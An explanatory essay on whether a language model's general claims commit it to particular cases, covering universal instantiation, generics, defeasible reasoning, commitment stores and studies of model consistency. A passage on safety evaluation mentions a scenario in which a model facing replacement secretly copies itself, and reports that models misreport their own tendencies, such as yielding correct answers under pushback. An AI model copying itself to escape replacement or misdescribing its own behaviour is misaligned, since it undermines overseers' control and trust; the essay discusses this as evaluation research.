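# Whether a language model's general claims commit it to particular cases

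## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask them about whole categories and about particular cases, and the answers are sometimes inconsistent. Suppose someone asks a model, in three separate conversations, whether all whales have ancestors that lived on land, whether the orca is a whale, and whether the orca has ancestors that lived on land. The model answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third.

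Something has gone wrong, but it takes some care to say what. Perhaps the model contradicted itself. Perhaps it never meant "all" strictly, or never held a view about whales in the first place. ("Answers" and "denies" describe the text that the model produces, and leave open whether any belief lies behind it.)

"All whales have ancestors that lived on land" is a universal claim because it attributes a property to every member of a kind, without exception. An instance of it is the claim that one particular whale, or one subkind such as the orca, has that property. "Birds fly" is a generic. Generics, as *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them, contain no word like "all" or "most", and they can be true despite exceptions such as penguins.

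### From all whales to the orca

Let F stand for "is a whale" and G for "has ancestors that lived on land", and let a be any one orca. The universal claim is then

∀x (Fx → Gx)

or, in words, "for every thing x, if x is a whale, then x has ancestors that lived on land". A rule called universal instantiation allows the step from a truth about everything to the same truth about one thing:

∀x (Fx → Gx), therefore Fa → Ga

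That gives "if this orca is a whale, then it has ancestors that lived on land", which is still only a conditional. The same rule gives an equally true conditional about a teapot. To get rid of the "if", a reasoner needs another rule, modus ponens, and another premise:

Fa → Ga and Fa, therefore Ga

Fa, the claim that this orca is a whale, is the membership premise. The universal claim does not contain it, and a model may accept the universal claim and reject the premise. Rejecting such a premise is often correct. The whale shark, for example, is a fish despite its name, so a model is right to answer yes about all whales and no about the whale shark.

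The orca, or killer whale, is a harder example because it belongs to the dolphin family, which zoologists count among the toothed whales. In the second conversation, a model might well have answered that the orca is a dolphin and therefore not a whale. That answer would be zoologically wrong, and the denial that orcas have land-living ancestors would still be false, but the three answers would be consistent with one another.

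The three answers actually given in the exchange have the forms ∀x (Fx → Gx), Fa and ¬Ga (the denial of Ga). They cannot all be true, although any two of them can. At least one answer is therefore false, but logic doesn't determine which. Someone who noticed the clash could give up the denial about the orca, reclassify the orca, or decide that the claim about all whales was too strong. The choice is easy here because the facts about whales are well known, but with a rule about honesty or a medical generalisation, a firm denial of the instance may be a good reason to reconsider the general claim.

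The proof also works only if words keep their meanings from one conversation to the next. If "whale" covers only the great whales in one answer and every toothed whale in another, F stands for two different properties and the conclusion doesn't follow. The name must also meet two conditions. The logician W. V. Quine held that universal instantiation works only where a term names something and the truth of the sentence depends only on which thing it names. Reports of belief often break the second condition, because a person can know one animal under two names without realizing that both refer to the same animal.

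### Meaning, commitment and belief

One can ask what the general sentence means, what a speaker commits to by asserting it, and what the speaker believes. The three answers usually match when the speaker is sincere and careful, so the questions are easy to confuse.

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, distinguished the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates this with the sentence "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street". Someone who asserts this sentence says the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is raining. Similarly, a speaker can assert that if the orca is a whale then it has ancestors that lived on land, without asserting anything about whether it is a whale.

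A speaker who asserts something becomes committed to it, which means that others may hold the speaker to it and the speaker must defend or withdraw it. Belief is separate from commitment, and whether believing a general claim means believing its instances depends on closure, the principle that people believe, or ought to believe, what follows from their beliefs.

The answers can differ, as when a museum guide tells a school class that all whales have ancestors that lived on land. Privately she believes that every animal appeared in its present form, but she knows the evidence points the other way and thinks the children should hear what it supports. Her sentence covers every whale, including the orca. If a pupil points to the orca skeleton and asks how she knows, she must either give grounds or retract the claim. Yet she does not believe the claim about orcas or any other whale. Philosophers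 call this a selfless assertion, in which the speaker disbelieves a claim that it would be rational to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennifer Lackey counts such assertions as proper, whereas a rule that one should assert only what one believes would forbid them. On either view, it would be a mistake to infer the guide's beliefs from her words or to excuse her from answering for the orca.

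Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, shows the same distinctions within one sentence. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The absurdity goes away if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds the rest as her own comment.

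Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave sentences of this kind to eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, and asked whether a speaker called Robin made sense. When Robin read the first half aloud in a classroom instead of asserting it, the models accepted the sentence more often, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. The classroom setting raised acceptance of an ordinary coherent sentence by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off. So the models' judgements respond to the difference between asserting words and reciting them.

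Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models reach those judgements by recalling a rule about such sentences, not by working out what Robin believes. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. A further test supports the conclusion. The researchers asked each model which sentences a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and separately which states of mind could lie behind a given sentence. The two sets of answers should match, but they didn't. For a speaker who has evidence of rain but believes that it is dry, the models chose only the sentence that it is not raining. When asked about the paradoxical sentence, however, they accepted that such a speaker could say it. This is a small-scale version of the orca problem, in which a model gives inconsistent answers to related questions asked separately.

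The study had models judge a fictional human speaker. Philosophers still dispute whether a model itself asserts anything when it answers a question. If it does not, it has no commitments of the ordinary kind.

### Where a model's answer comes from

Training sets the values of the model's weights, which are a very large set of numbers. To produce an answer, the program uses the weights and the text of the conversation to calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

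A setting called temperature controls how far the program strays from the most likely token. At zero it always takes the most likely one, but its answers can still vary between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round their intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can change with the number of requests the server handles together, which depends on how many other people are using it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a direct check on ten models, with five runs each. Nine gave users no control over temperature. The other accepted a setting of zero, but its answers matched across runs no more often than those of the other nine. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which answers varied under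 settings that users would expect to be deterministic.

Sampling can produce a contradiction in the orca exchange even when the model's usual answers are consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says yes 95 times in 100 when asked whether all whales have land-living ancestors, yes 95 times in 100 when asked whether the orca is a whale, and no 10 times in 100 when asked whether the orca has land-living ancestors. If someone asks each question once, the answers will contradict each other about 9 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10). A single contradictory set of answers is therefore weak evidence of a settled conflict.

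We should not attribute too much to chance, though. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares the judgements of models and people on the same items, repeated runs of a model mostly clustered around one response. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. If a model that varies so little denies the instance on every run, sampling is a poor explanation for the denial.

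The context is the text that the program runs through the weights. Separate conversations with one model share the weights but no text, unless the product carries notes over from one to the next. So when the model answered the question about the orca's ancestors, its input included neither of its earlier answers. It had not forgotten them, as a person might forget on Friday what they said on Monday, because it never had them in that conversation. If the three questions had come in a single conversation, the model could have copied its earlier answers or reasoned from them. A separate-context test, which asks the general and the particular question in different conversations, therefore measures something different from a test that asks both in one.

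Training also shapes the character in which a model answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this in two stages in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, the model learns to continue all kinds of documents, including the speech of many real and fictional characters. In post-training, developers adjust the weights towards one character, or persona, called the Assistant. On this account, a user's question begins a dialogue, and the model's answer is the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the account and adds that different personas have led to different behaviour.

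The account explains some odd sentences. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Those words fit the human writers in its training data. They don't imply that Claude has ancestors, because the membership premise that would apply them to Claude is false.

If there is a contradiction about the orca, it is not obvious who or what has contradicted itself. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes several things that might have mental states: the model as its architecture and weights define it, the hardware that runs it, the single conversation, and two further candidates that involve the persona. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, with "quasi-beliefs" in place of beliefs. On his view, three conversations about whales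 involve three such entities, and none of them has contradicted itself. If the believer is instead the model defined by its weights, one believer gave all three answers. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to report what "the model" believes, but little to a customer who relies on the product, since the advice conflicts either way.

### Why evaluators ask general questions

Evaluators test how language models behave, but they cannot test every case. They often ask a model a few general questions, such as whether it would ever deceive a user, and infer from its replies how it will answer or act in thousands of particular cases.

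In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) identify two assumptions behind this practice. The first is that a model's replies to short written scenarios carry over to what it does as an agent, when surrounding software gives it tools and a stream of information. The second is that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the rest. Psychologists similarly require that people who score high on an extraversion questionnaire also behave like extraverts.

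Their own example shows why the membership premise matters. In a questionnaire, the model reads explicitly that its company will replace it tomorrow, and it has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about an update and a list of files, and would have to infer from these what was happening. A model could fully accept "I never copy myself to escape replacement" and still break it because it didn't recognise that a file transfer was a case of copying itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their argument preliminary and the question open.

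There is evidence that models predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user pushes back, and compared the predictions with measured rates on nine evaluations. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to +0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28. Part of the failure comes from models that predict 0% everywhere. This is in effect a universal claim, "I never do that", which cannot identify the situations in which the model does do it, and it is scored as zero.

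Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more consistency among a model's answers about the same case. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments) and asked for sixteen outputs on each case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. From some of these outputs they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief about that case, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the remaining outputs in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, so these models' answers are not just noise. But a model can be this consistent about the orca, and just as consistent about whales in general, and still give answers about the two that cannot all be true.

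## What general sentences say about single cases

The model's answers about the orca contradict each other because "All whales have ancestors that lived on land" allows no exceptions. If the model had instead accepted "Birds fly", agreed that the penguin is a bird, and denied that the penguin flies, all three answers would have been right. Before calling a model inconsistent, we have to find out which kind of general sentence it accepted, and the wording doesn't always make this clear.

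### Four kinds of general sentence

| Sentence | Does one counterexample refute it? | What it licenses about a named case |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: "All whales have ancestors that lived on land" | Yes | The orca has such ancestors, given that it is a whale |
| Universal with a restricted domain: "Everyone has arrived" | Yes, if the missing person belongs to the group in question | Ana has arrived, given that she belongs to the group |
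| "Most" claim: "Most whale species have teeth" | No | A whale species probably has teeth, if one knows nothing else about it |
| Generic: "Birds fly" | No | Usually, that Tweety the bird flies, until there is reason to think her an exception |

A host who says "Everyone has arrived" at a dinner party means everyone she invited, not everyone alive. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó hold that this narrowing is part of what the sentence means, because the noun comes with an unpronounced variable whose value the context supplies. On a rival view, the sentence literally means that everyone in the world has arrived, and the guests infer the narrower message because the host could not have meant something so absurd. On both views, a stranger in another city is not a counterexample to what the host meant.

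With D for the group in question, the claim has the form

∀x ((Fx ∧ Dx) → Gx)

To conclude that Ana has arrived, a guest needs to know that Ana is a person and that the host invited her. This extra premise, Da, is easy to overlook because no word in the sentence expresses it, and it can change between conversations. A model might accept "All the students passed" in a conversation about one class, then deny in another that Ben, who took a different course, passed. An evaluator can keep the domain fixed by writing it into the question ("all whale species alive today"). This also stops anyone from dismissing an awkward case afterwards by saying the claim never covered it.

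A claim about most members of a group can be true even if some members are exceptions. "Most whale species have teeth" is true, although blue whales and humpbacks have none. A model can accept that sentence and deny that either species has teeth without contradicting itself. But the sentence does limit the model's answers taken together. If an evaluator asked about every whale species by name, the model would contradict itself by accepting the sentence and answering "no teeth" for half or more of them.

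### What a generic means

No single percentage threshold explains which generic sentences people accept. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019) compares "Robins lay eggs", which sounds true, with "Robins are female", which doesn't, even though about half of all robins have each property. People also accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", even though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it, and reject "Canadians are right-handed", though most Canadians are.

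A generic can sound false even when the matching universal claim is true, which counts against treating generics as less strict universal claims. Tessler and Goodman give an example from the linguist Ariel Cohen. Suppose all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happen to have even social security numbers. "All Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would then be true, but "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false, because it suggests that the number has something to do with being a justice. So a model can consistently accept a universal claim and every one of its instances but reject the matching generic.

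Linguists often represent generics with a silent operator called Gen. It joins a restrictor, which picks out the kind, to a matrix, which gives the property. The philosophers James Ravi Kirkpatrick and Rachel Katharine Sterken use it in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where "A lion has a tail" becomes, slightly simplified,

Gen[x] (x is a lion; x has a tail)

or roughly "if x is a lion, then typically x has a tail". "Typically" is only a placeholder here. As Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, point out, linguists agree neither on what Gen means nor on whether it exists. Sarah-Jane Leslie holds that generics express a basic habit of generalising from what strikes us as characteristic, distinctive or dangerous, without any counting. Sterken has argued elsewhere that Gen works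 like the word "that" and picks out different generalisations in different contexts.

Tessler and Goodman keep the counting and make it vague. They write p for prevalence, the probability that the next member of the kind will have the property. "Some" then requires p > 0 and "most" requires p > 0.5. A generic requires p > θ, where θ is a threshold that the sentence leaves open. The hearer considers every possible threshold and combines them with what she already believed about the property:

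L(p, θ | generic) ∝ [p > θ] · P(θ) · P(p)

The bracket equals 1 when p exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. P(θ) is uniform over the threshold's range, and P(p) is the hearer's prior belief about prevalence. If the hearer has no idea how common the property is, P(p) is flat between 0 and 1. A prevalence of 0.9 exceeds nine tenths of the possible thresholds and a prevalence of 0.1 exceeds one tenth, so each prevalence is weighted in proportion to its size. Her updated belief has density 2p and mean 2/3. After hearing an unfamiliar generic about an unfamiliar kind, she should give odds of two to one that the next member has the property.

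The result depends on what she already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks 60 in 100 kinds of animal have no egg-laying members, and that in the other 40 only the females, half the members, lay eggs. "Robins lay eggs" rules out a prevalence of zero, so her probability that half of all robins lay eggs rises from 0.4 to 1. She learns nothing from "Robins are female", since she already expected half of them to be female. On Tessler and Goodman's account, people endorse a generic when it would bring a hearer's beliefs closer to the truth, which explains why "Robins lay eggs" sounds right and "Robins are female" doesn't. A good generic may therefore leave only an even chance that a particular robin lays eggs, and no chance once she learns that the robin is male.

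Most generics in actual use are stronger than that. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues took 970 generics from web pages and Reddit comments, put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each, and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for a Mistral model to predict. "All" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%. The measure depends on what language models from 2023 and 2024 had learned, not on a count of animals, but it suggests that nearly one generic in five gives little support to a conclusion about a named member.

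### Reasoning that later facts can overturn

Where a generic does support such a conclusion, the inference is defeasible. Kirkpatrick and Sterken call the basic pattern defeasible modus ponens: birds fly, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. This looks like the proof about the orca, but new information can cancel its conclusion. That cannot happen in deductive logic, which is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. If the premises are that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, learning that Tweety is a penguin doesn't cancel the conclusion, and if Tweety turns out not to fly, one of the premises was false. When the first premise is only that birds fly, learning that Tweety is a penguin cancels the conclusion without making either premise false.

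Logicians have studied what one should conclude when generics conflict. Under the penguin principle, the more specific generic takes precedence. For example, mammals live on land, but whales don't, and all whales are mammals. One should therefore conclude that an orca, which is a whale, doesn't live on land. The principle is less secure when members of the narrower kind only generally belong to the wider one. Adults have jobs and college students don't, so Sam, a college student, presumably has no job, but some college students are not yet adults.

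Sometimes neither generic is more specific. In the Nixon diamond, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists, and Republicans are not. Nothing favours one generic over the other, so one should draw no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. One may still draw a conclusion that both lines of reasoning support. If Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active, then Nixon is presumably politically active.

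A model that accepts "Birds fly" but denies that Tweety flies may have information about Tweety, or it may be taking another generic into account. The same applies to a model's stated principles if "I keep users' secrets" is a generic. Denying that Tweety flies is hard to defend only when the model has no relevant information except that Tweety is a bird.

### How people use generics

People distinguish universal claims from generics such as "Ducks lay eggs" less sharply than logicians do. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?* (2011), Sarah-Jane Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg asked adults to judge universal claims such as "All ducks lay eggs". Participants often called them true, although they knew that only females lay eggs. The researchers named this the generic overgeneralisation effect, in which people accept a universal claim because the matching generic is true. A further experiment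 counted against the explanation that participants tacitly restricted the claim to female ducks. The effect also persisted among people who had judged moments earlier that male ducks don't lay eggs.

A person who says that all ducks lay eggs and then denies that a drake does has given the same combination of answers as the model in the orca example. The person most likely answered the question about "all ducks" as if it were about the generic sentence "ducks lay eggs". Language models learn from what people write, so we should consider the same explanation before concluding that a model holds two firm and contradictory views.

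People also move readily from a generic to the members of the kind. Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010) found that people accept generics about invented animals on fairly weak evidence, but take the same generics, when someone else asserts them, to mean that nearly all the animals have the property. With familiar kinds, people know more and infer less. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reproduce a formula that Ryu, Yang and Park fitted in 2022 to people's ratings of generics such as "Ducks lay eggs":

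A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to +3. P is prevalence, from 0 to 100, which people rated by answering a question about a single case: "Suppose you encounter a duck X. How likely is it that X lays eggs?" C is cue validity, from −3 to +3, which is how strongly the property points to the kind. For example, a mane is a strong sign of a lion.

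With a prevalence of 10 and a cue validity of 2.5, the predicted acceptability is 1.24, so people on the whole accept the sentence, even though they rate the chance that a given member has the property at only 10 in 100. With the same prevalence and a cue validity of −1, the prediction drops to −2.47, a firm rejection. People who accept a generic about a familiar kind are therefore not saying what to expect of any one member.

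People also depart from the logicians' patterns when they reason about exceptions. If dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog, the usual formal answer is that Fido is presumably still hairy. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier in which people often resisted such inferences when the individual was already an exception in some other respect. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that score models only against experts' rules.

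### Whether models tell "birds" from "all birds"

Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models, including the 2026 reasoning models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, for the same ratings that people had given, plus several more. Like people, the models balanced prevalence against cue validity, though less clearly. The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was usually whether it judged the statement accurate, but the models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. So when a model rejects a generic, that doesn't show that it judges most members to lack the property. It could reject the sentence about Canadians and still predict that any given Canadian is right-handed.

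Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether models carry a generic over to a named individual, which Abassy and colleagues did not. Their 28 models mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now a historical baseline. They put eight patterns of inference to the models in three versions. The first asked whether a conclusion could reasonably or defeasibly be inferred from a generic, the second whether it followed deductively from the same generic, and the third whether it followed deductively from the sentence with "all". The models could answer only yes or no. For defeasible modus ponens, the correct answers are yes, no and yes, and mean accuracy was 80.5%, 25.1% and 74.8%. The models thus usually accepted the reasonable inference about Tweety, but most of the time they also called it a deduction.

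Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either fail to separate defeasible from deductive inference or read generics as universal claims. The models' written reasoning gives this some direct support. GPT-4 wrote that a generic about invented creatures called snerfs implied something about all snerfs. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the premises that hummingbirds drink nectar and that Frank, a hummingbird, doesn't. It treated Frank as a counterexample to the generic and rejected the inference that another hummingbird, Henry, drinks nectar. Among models that scored above 75% when they answered directly, asking them to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

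The low scores on the "all" versions are weaker evidence on one reading, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken do not propose. They count yes as the correct answer in every "all" version. In four of the eight patterns the premises are consistent, and the models scored between 65 and 75%. In the other four, a premise contradicts the universal claim or casts doubt on it, and the models scored between 7 and 38%. In one of these, the premises are that all heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. The question is whether it follows that B is on the table. Logically it does, because the universal claim and the premise that B is heavy are enough to imply it. But anyone who understands "all" can see that block A refutes the universal claim, and may answer no for that reason.

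In the most extreme pattern, the premises are that all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety doesn't fly, and the question is whether it follows that Tweety flies. "Yes" counts as correct because contradictory premises entail everything, including the denial of one of them. Only 7% of answers were "yes", but this is little evidence of a failure to understand "all".

It helps to turn the accuracy scores into the share of yes answers:

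| Further premise | Reasonable, from the generic | Deductive, from the generic | Deductive, from "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (defeasible modus ponens) | 80.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| The individual lacks the property, so it isn't of the kind | 80.3% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| An irrelevant fact about the individual | 75.8% | 68.8% | 67.7% |
| An irrelevant generic | 73.0% | 69.9% | 65.4% |
| Another member may be an exception | 62.1% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
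| Another member is an exception | 59.2% | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| Another member is an exception, plus an irrelevant fact | 60.6% | 45.0% | 31.5% |
| The individual itself is an exception | 13.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

In the four consistent patterns at the top, replacing the generic with "all" changed the share of yes answers by less than 5 percentage points. This supports Kirkpatrick and Sterken, since a model that distinguished the two would have answered yes much more often with "all". Kirkpatrick and Sterken also suggest that some models answer yes by default. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models nearly always answered no when a premise denied the conclusion outright.

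The effect of "all" was larger in the two patterns where the premises state that another member is an exception. It lowered the share of yes answers by 9 points in one and 13.5 in the other, as expected if some models' answers reflected that an exception refutes "all" but not the generic. This is only weak evidence, because the figures are averages over very different models. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking whether the premises can all be true before asking what follows from them.

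No one seems to have repeated the full comparison on 2026 models. The nearest recent result comes from *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text. It found that the three wordings in its title limited the models' inferences in broadly the same way as they limit people's. This is some evidence against the view that models generally ignore the word "all".

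### What an exception does to a model's answers

People normally go on believing that birds fly after someone mentions penguins. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven open-weight models of that period, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, do the same. Each model first accepted a generic such as "Birds fly", then received another sentence and answered the question about the generic again. The added sentence was an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or something irrelevant. One set of generics came from common knowledge, and the other used placeholder properties, as in "Birds have property P" followed by "Eagles do not have property P".

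Exceptions lowered agreement in every model on both sets. On the abstract set, four of the seven models never accepted the generic again. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as in line with human non-monotonic reasoning. But a non-monotonic reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin withdraws "Tweety flies" and keeps "Birds fly". Leidinger and colleagues also write that people keep their generics despite exceptions, and that a classical reasoner would reject "Birds fly" on learning about penguins. By that standard, the models behaved like classical reasoners and unlike people.

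The description is easier to defend for the abstract set. A person who knows nothing about property P except that someone said birds have it may well become less sure that they do after hearing that eagles lack it. In Tessler and Goodman's terms, the exception is evidence of a lower prevalence. This defense does not apply to "Stimulants can be used to treat ADHD", which Llama 2, Starling and Mixtral accepted on its own and rejected after reading an example.

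The results for the other added sentences cast doubt on both descriptions. Supporting examples also lowered agreement significantly in every model, and on the abstract set Mixtral's agreement fell below 10% after them. Irrelevant sentences pushed five of the seven models below 20% on that set. Many of the drops remained when Leidinger and colleagues put the example and the question into a single message, so those drops did not depend on the user asking twice, which can sound like a complaint about the first answer. When a model had at first rejected a generic, its agreement rose after supporting examples, irrelevant sentences and even exceptions. Much of the change in agreement therefore came from adding text, whatever its content.

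The model OpenHermes came closer to an orderly pattern. It kept agreeing with abstract generics about birds and mammals after every supporting or irrelevant example and stopped agreeing after an exception, as someone would who took the generic to mean "all". But its agreement didn't fall much when the exception and the question came in one message, so it would be rash to conclude that even this model had a settled understanding of the generic.

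Newer models have shown nearly the opposite fault, though on a different question. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.1 and several Gemma 4 models, about a particular conclusion instead of the generic itself. Each conversation began with default rules about things with invented names, such as Kitylu, so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. The model then received new facts one at a time and said after each one whether the conclusion held. A fixed procedure for applying the rules determined the correct answer.

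In the tests with chains of default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its existing conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the new fact defeated it. In effect, it still answered that Tweety flies after being told that Tweety was an exception. The gap shrank to 25 points in the tests where properties pass down from a kind to its subkinds. When given irrelevant facts about other branches of such a hierarchy, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer on fewer than 1% of turns, compared with 36% for the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

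Not all recent models share this fault. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of only 9 points with the default rules. Qwen3-32B's gap was 67 points when it answered directly but about 1 point when it reasoned at length first. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found the reverse when they asked many of their older models to reason step by step. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how many of the scored errors people would also make.

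GPT-5-mini gave the strangest combination of answers. When a new fact defeated a conclusion the model accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20.3% of the time. Generics allow exceptions, but that can't excuse the wrong answers, because the new fact bore on the case in question. The correct labels may not show much understanding either. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions for some of the other models, Gemma 4 31B went from labelling such facts correctly 97% of the time to 26%.

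## What asserting a general claim commits a speaker to

The museum guide who told a school class about the ancestors of whales didn't believe what she said, but she was still committed to what it implied about orcas. The pupils could hold her to her words because everyone had heard them. Philosophers who study argument have tried to work out what such a speaker is committed to, including cases she never mentioned, by writing rules for conversations like the rules of a game.

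### A public record of what people have said

The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the commitment store in *Fallacies* (1970). Each participant in a discussion has one, which lists the statements they currently stand by. When someone makes a statement, it enters her store, and the listener's too unless he objects. It leaves a store when its owner withdraws it. Hamblin stressed that the store need not match anyone's beliefs, since people also commit themselves by saying things they don't believe.

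Two of the moves his rules allow matter for general claims. A participant may ask "why?" about a statement in the other's store, and the other must then give a reason or withdraw it. A participant may also ask the other to resolve an obvious contradiction in her store, and she must then withdraw one of the conflicting statements. The table shows an invented discussion between Nora and Theo under a simplified version of these rules. As before, F means being a whale, G means having ancestors that lived on land, and a is an orca.

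| Move | Nora's commitment store afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nora asserts that all whales have ancestors that lived on land | ∀x (Fx → Gx) |
| Theo asks whether the orca is a whale | No change |
| Nora answers that it is | ∀x (Fx → Gx), Fa |
| Theo asks why she thinks that the orca has ancestors that lived on land | No change: she can reply that she hasn't said so |
| Theo asks whether it has them, and Nora answers that it hasn't | ∀x (Fx → Gx), Fa, ¬Ga |
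| Theo asks her to resolve the contradiction | No change yet, but she must withdraw something |
| Nora withdraws her denial | ∀x (Fx → Gx), Fa |
| Theo repeats his question, and Nora answers that the orca does have such ancestors | ∀x (Fx → Gx), Fa, Ga |
| Theo asks why, and Nora points to her claims about all whales and about the orca | No change |

Theo's first "why" comes too early, because the store contains only what Nora has said and she has not yet said anything about the orca's ancestors. But it seems wrong that she should owe him no answer at that point, since she has already made a claim about all whales and told him that the orca is one.

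According to Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), a speaker is also committed to what follows from the commitments she acknowledges, whether or not she notices. Each listener keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to, and Theo may enter Ga on Nora's score as soon as she agrees that the orca is a whale. Brandom also distinguishes inferences that pass on a commitment from those that pass on only an entitlement. Inferences from a universal claim pass on a commitment. By contrast, someone who says "Birds fly" and agrees that Tweety is a bird is entitled to say that Tweety flies, but she may decline to say it without taking anything back.

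Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), distinguish explicit commitments from veiled ones, which a person has never expressed and may not be aware of. Veiled commitments include more than logical consequences. Nora might have assumed that dolphins aren't whales, which would explain her denial better than carelessness does. Walton and Krabbe think a good discussion makes such assumptions explicit.

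They also distinguish asserting a claim, which obliges the speaker to defend it on request, from conceding it, which only lets the other side argue from it. Nora's "yes" about the orca may have been a concession, in which case Theo can use it against her but can't demand her zoological evidence. Similarly, an evaluator who collects yes-or-no answers from a model can't tell from a bare "yes" whether the model has asserted the claim or conceded it.

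### The argument from the general claim to the instance

Brandom's view that Nora has a commitment about the orca before she mentions its ancestors rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Nora has asserted that all whales have ancestors that lived on land, and she has not withdrawn it.
2. She has asserted that the orca is a whale, in the same sense of "whale", and she has not withdrawn that either.
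3. Asserting a claim commits the speaker to it until she withdraws it.
4. The two claims together entail that the orca has ancestors that lived on land.
5. A speaker with commitments to several claims also has a commitment to whatever they jointly entail.
6. Therefore, Nora has a commitment to the claim that the orca has ancestors that lived on land.

Anyone who heard the conversation can check what Nora asserted and whether she withdrew it, and the entailment is elementary logic. The disputable step is premise 5. Without any restriction, it makes a person who asserts the axioms of arithmetic answerable for every theorem, including those that no one has yet proved. That is less strange than it sounds, because a borrower who signs for a loan at compound interest owes the full sum whether or not she has calculated it. A more cautious theorist could limit premise 5 to consequences that a competent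 speaker can see in a step or two, and the conclusion about the orca would still follow. (Whether Nora also believes everything that follows from her beliefs is a separate matter.)

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in the journal *Mind* in which a tortoise accepts a general claim and accepts that a particular case falls under it, but doesn't accept the conclusion about that case. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other.

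Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion. He asks why he should accept that the conclusion follows from the three premises. Achilles adds a fourth premise, that if those three are true then the conclusion must be true, and the exchange goes on without end.

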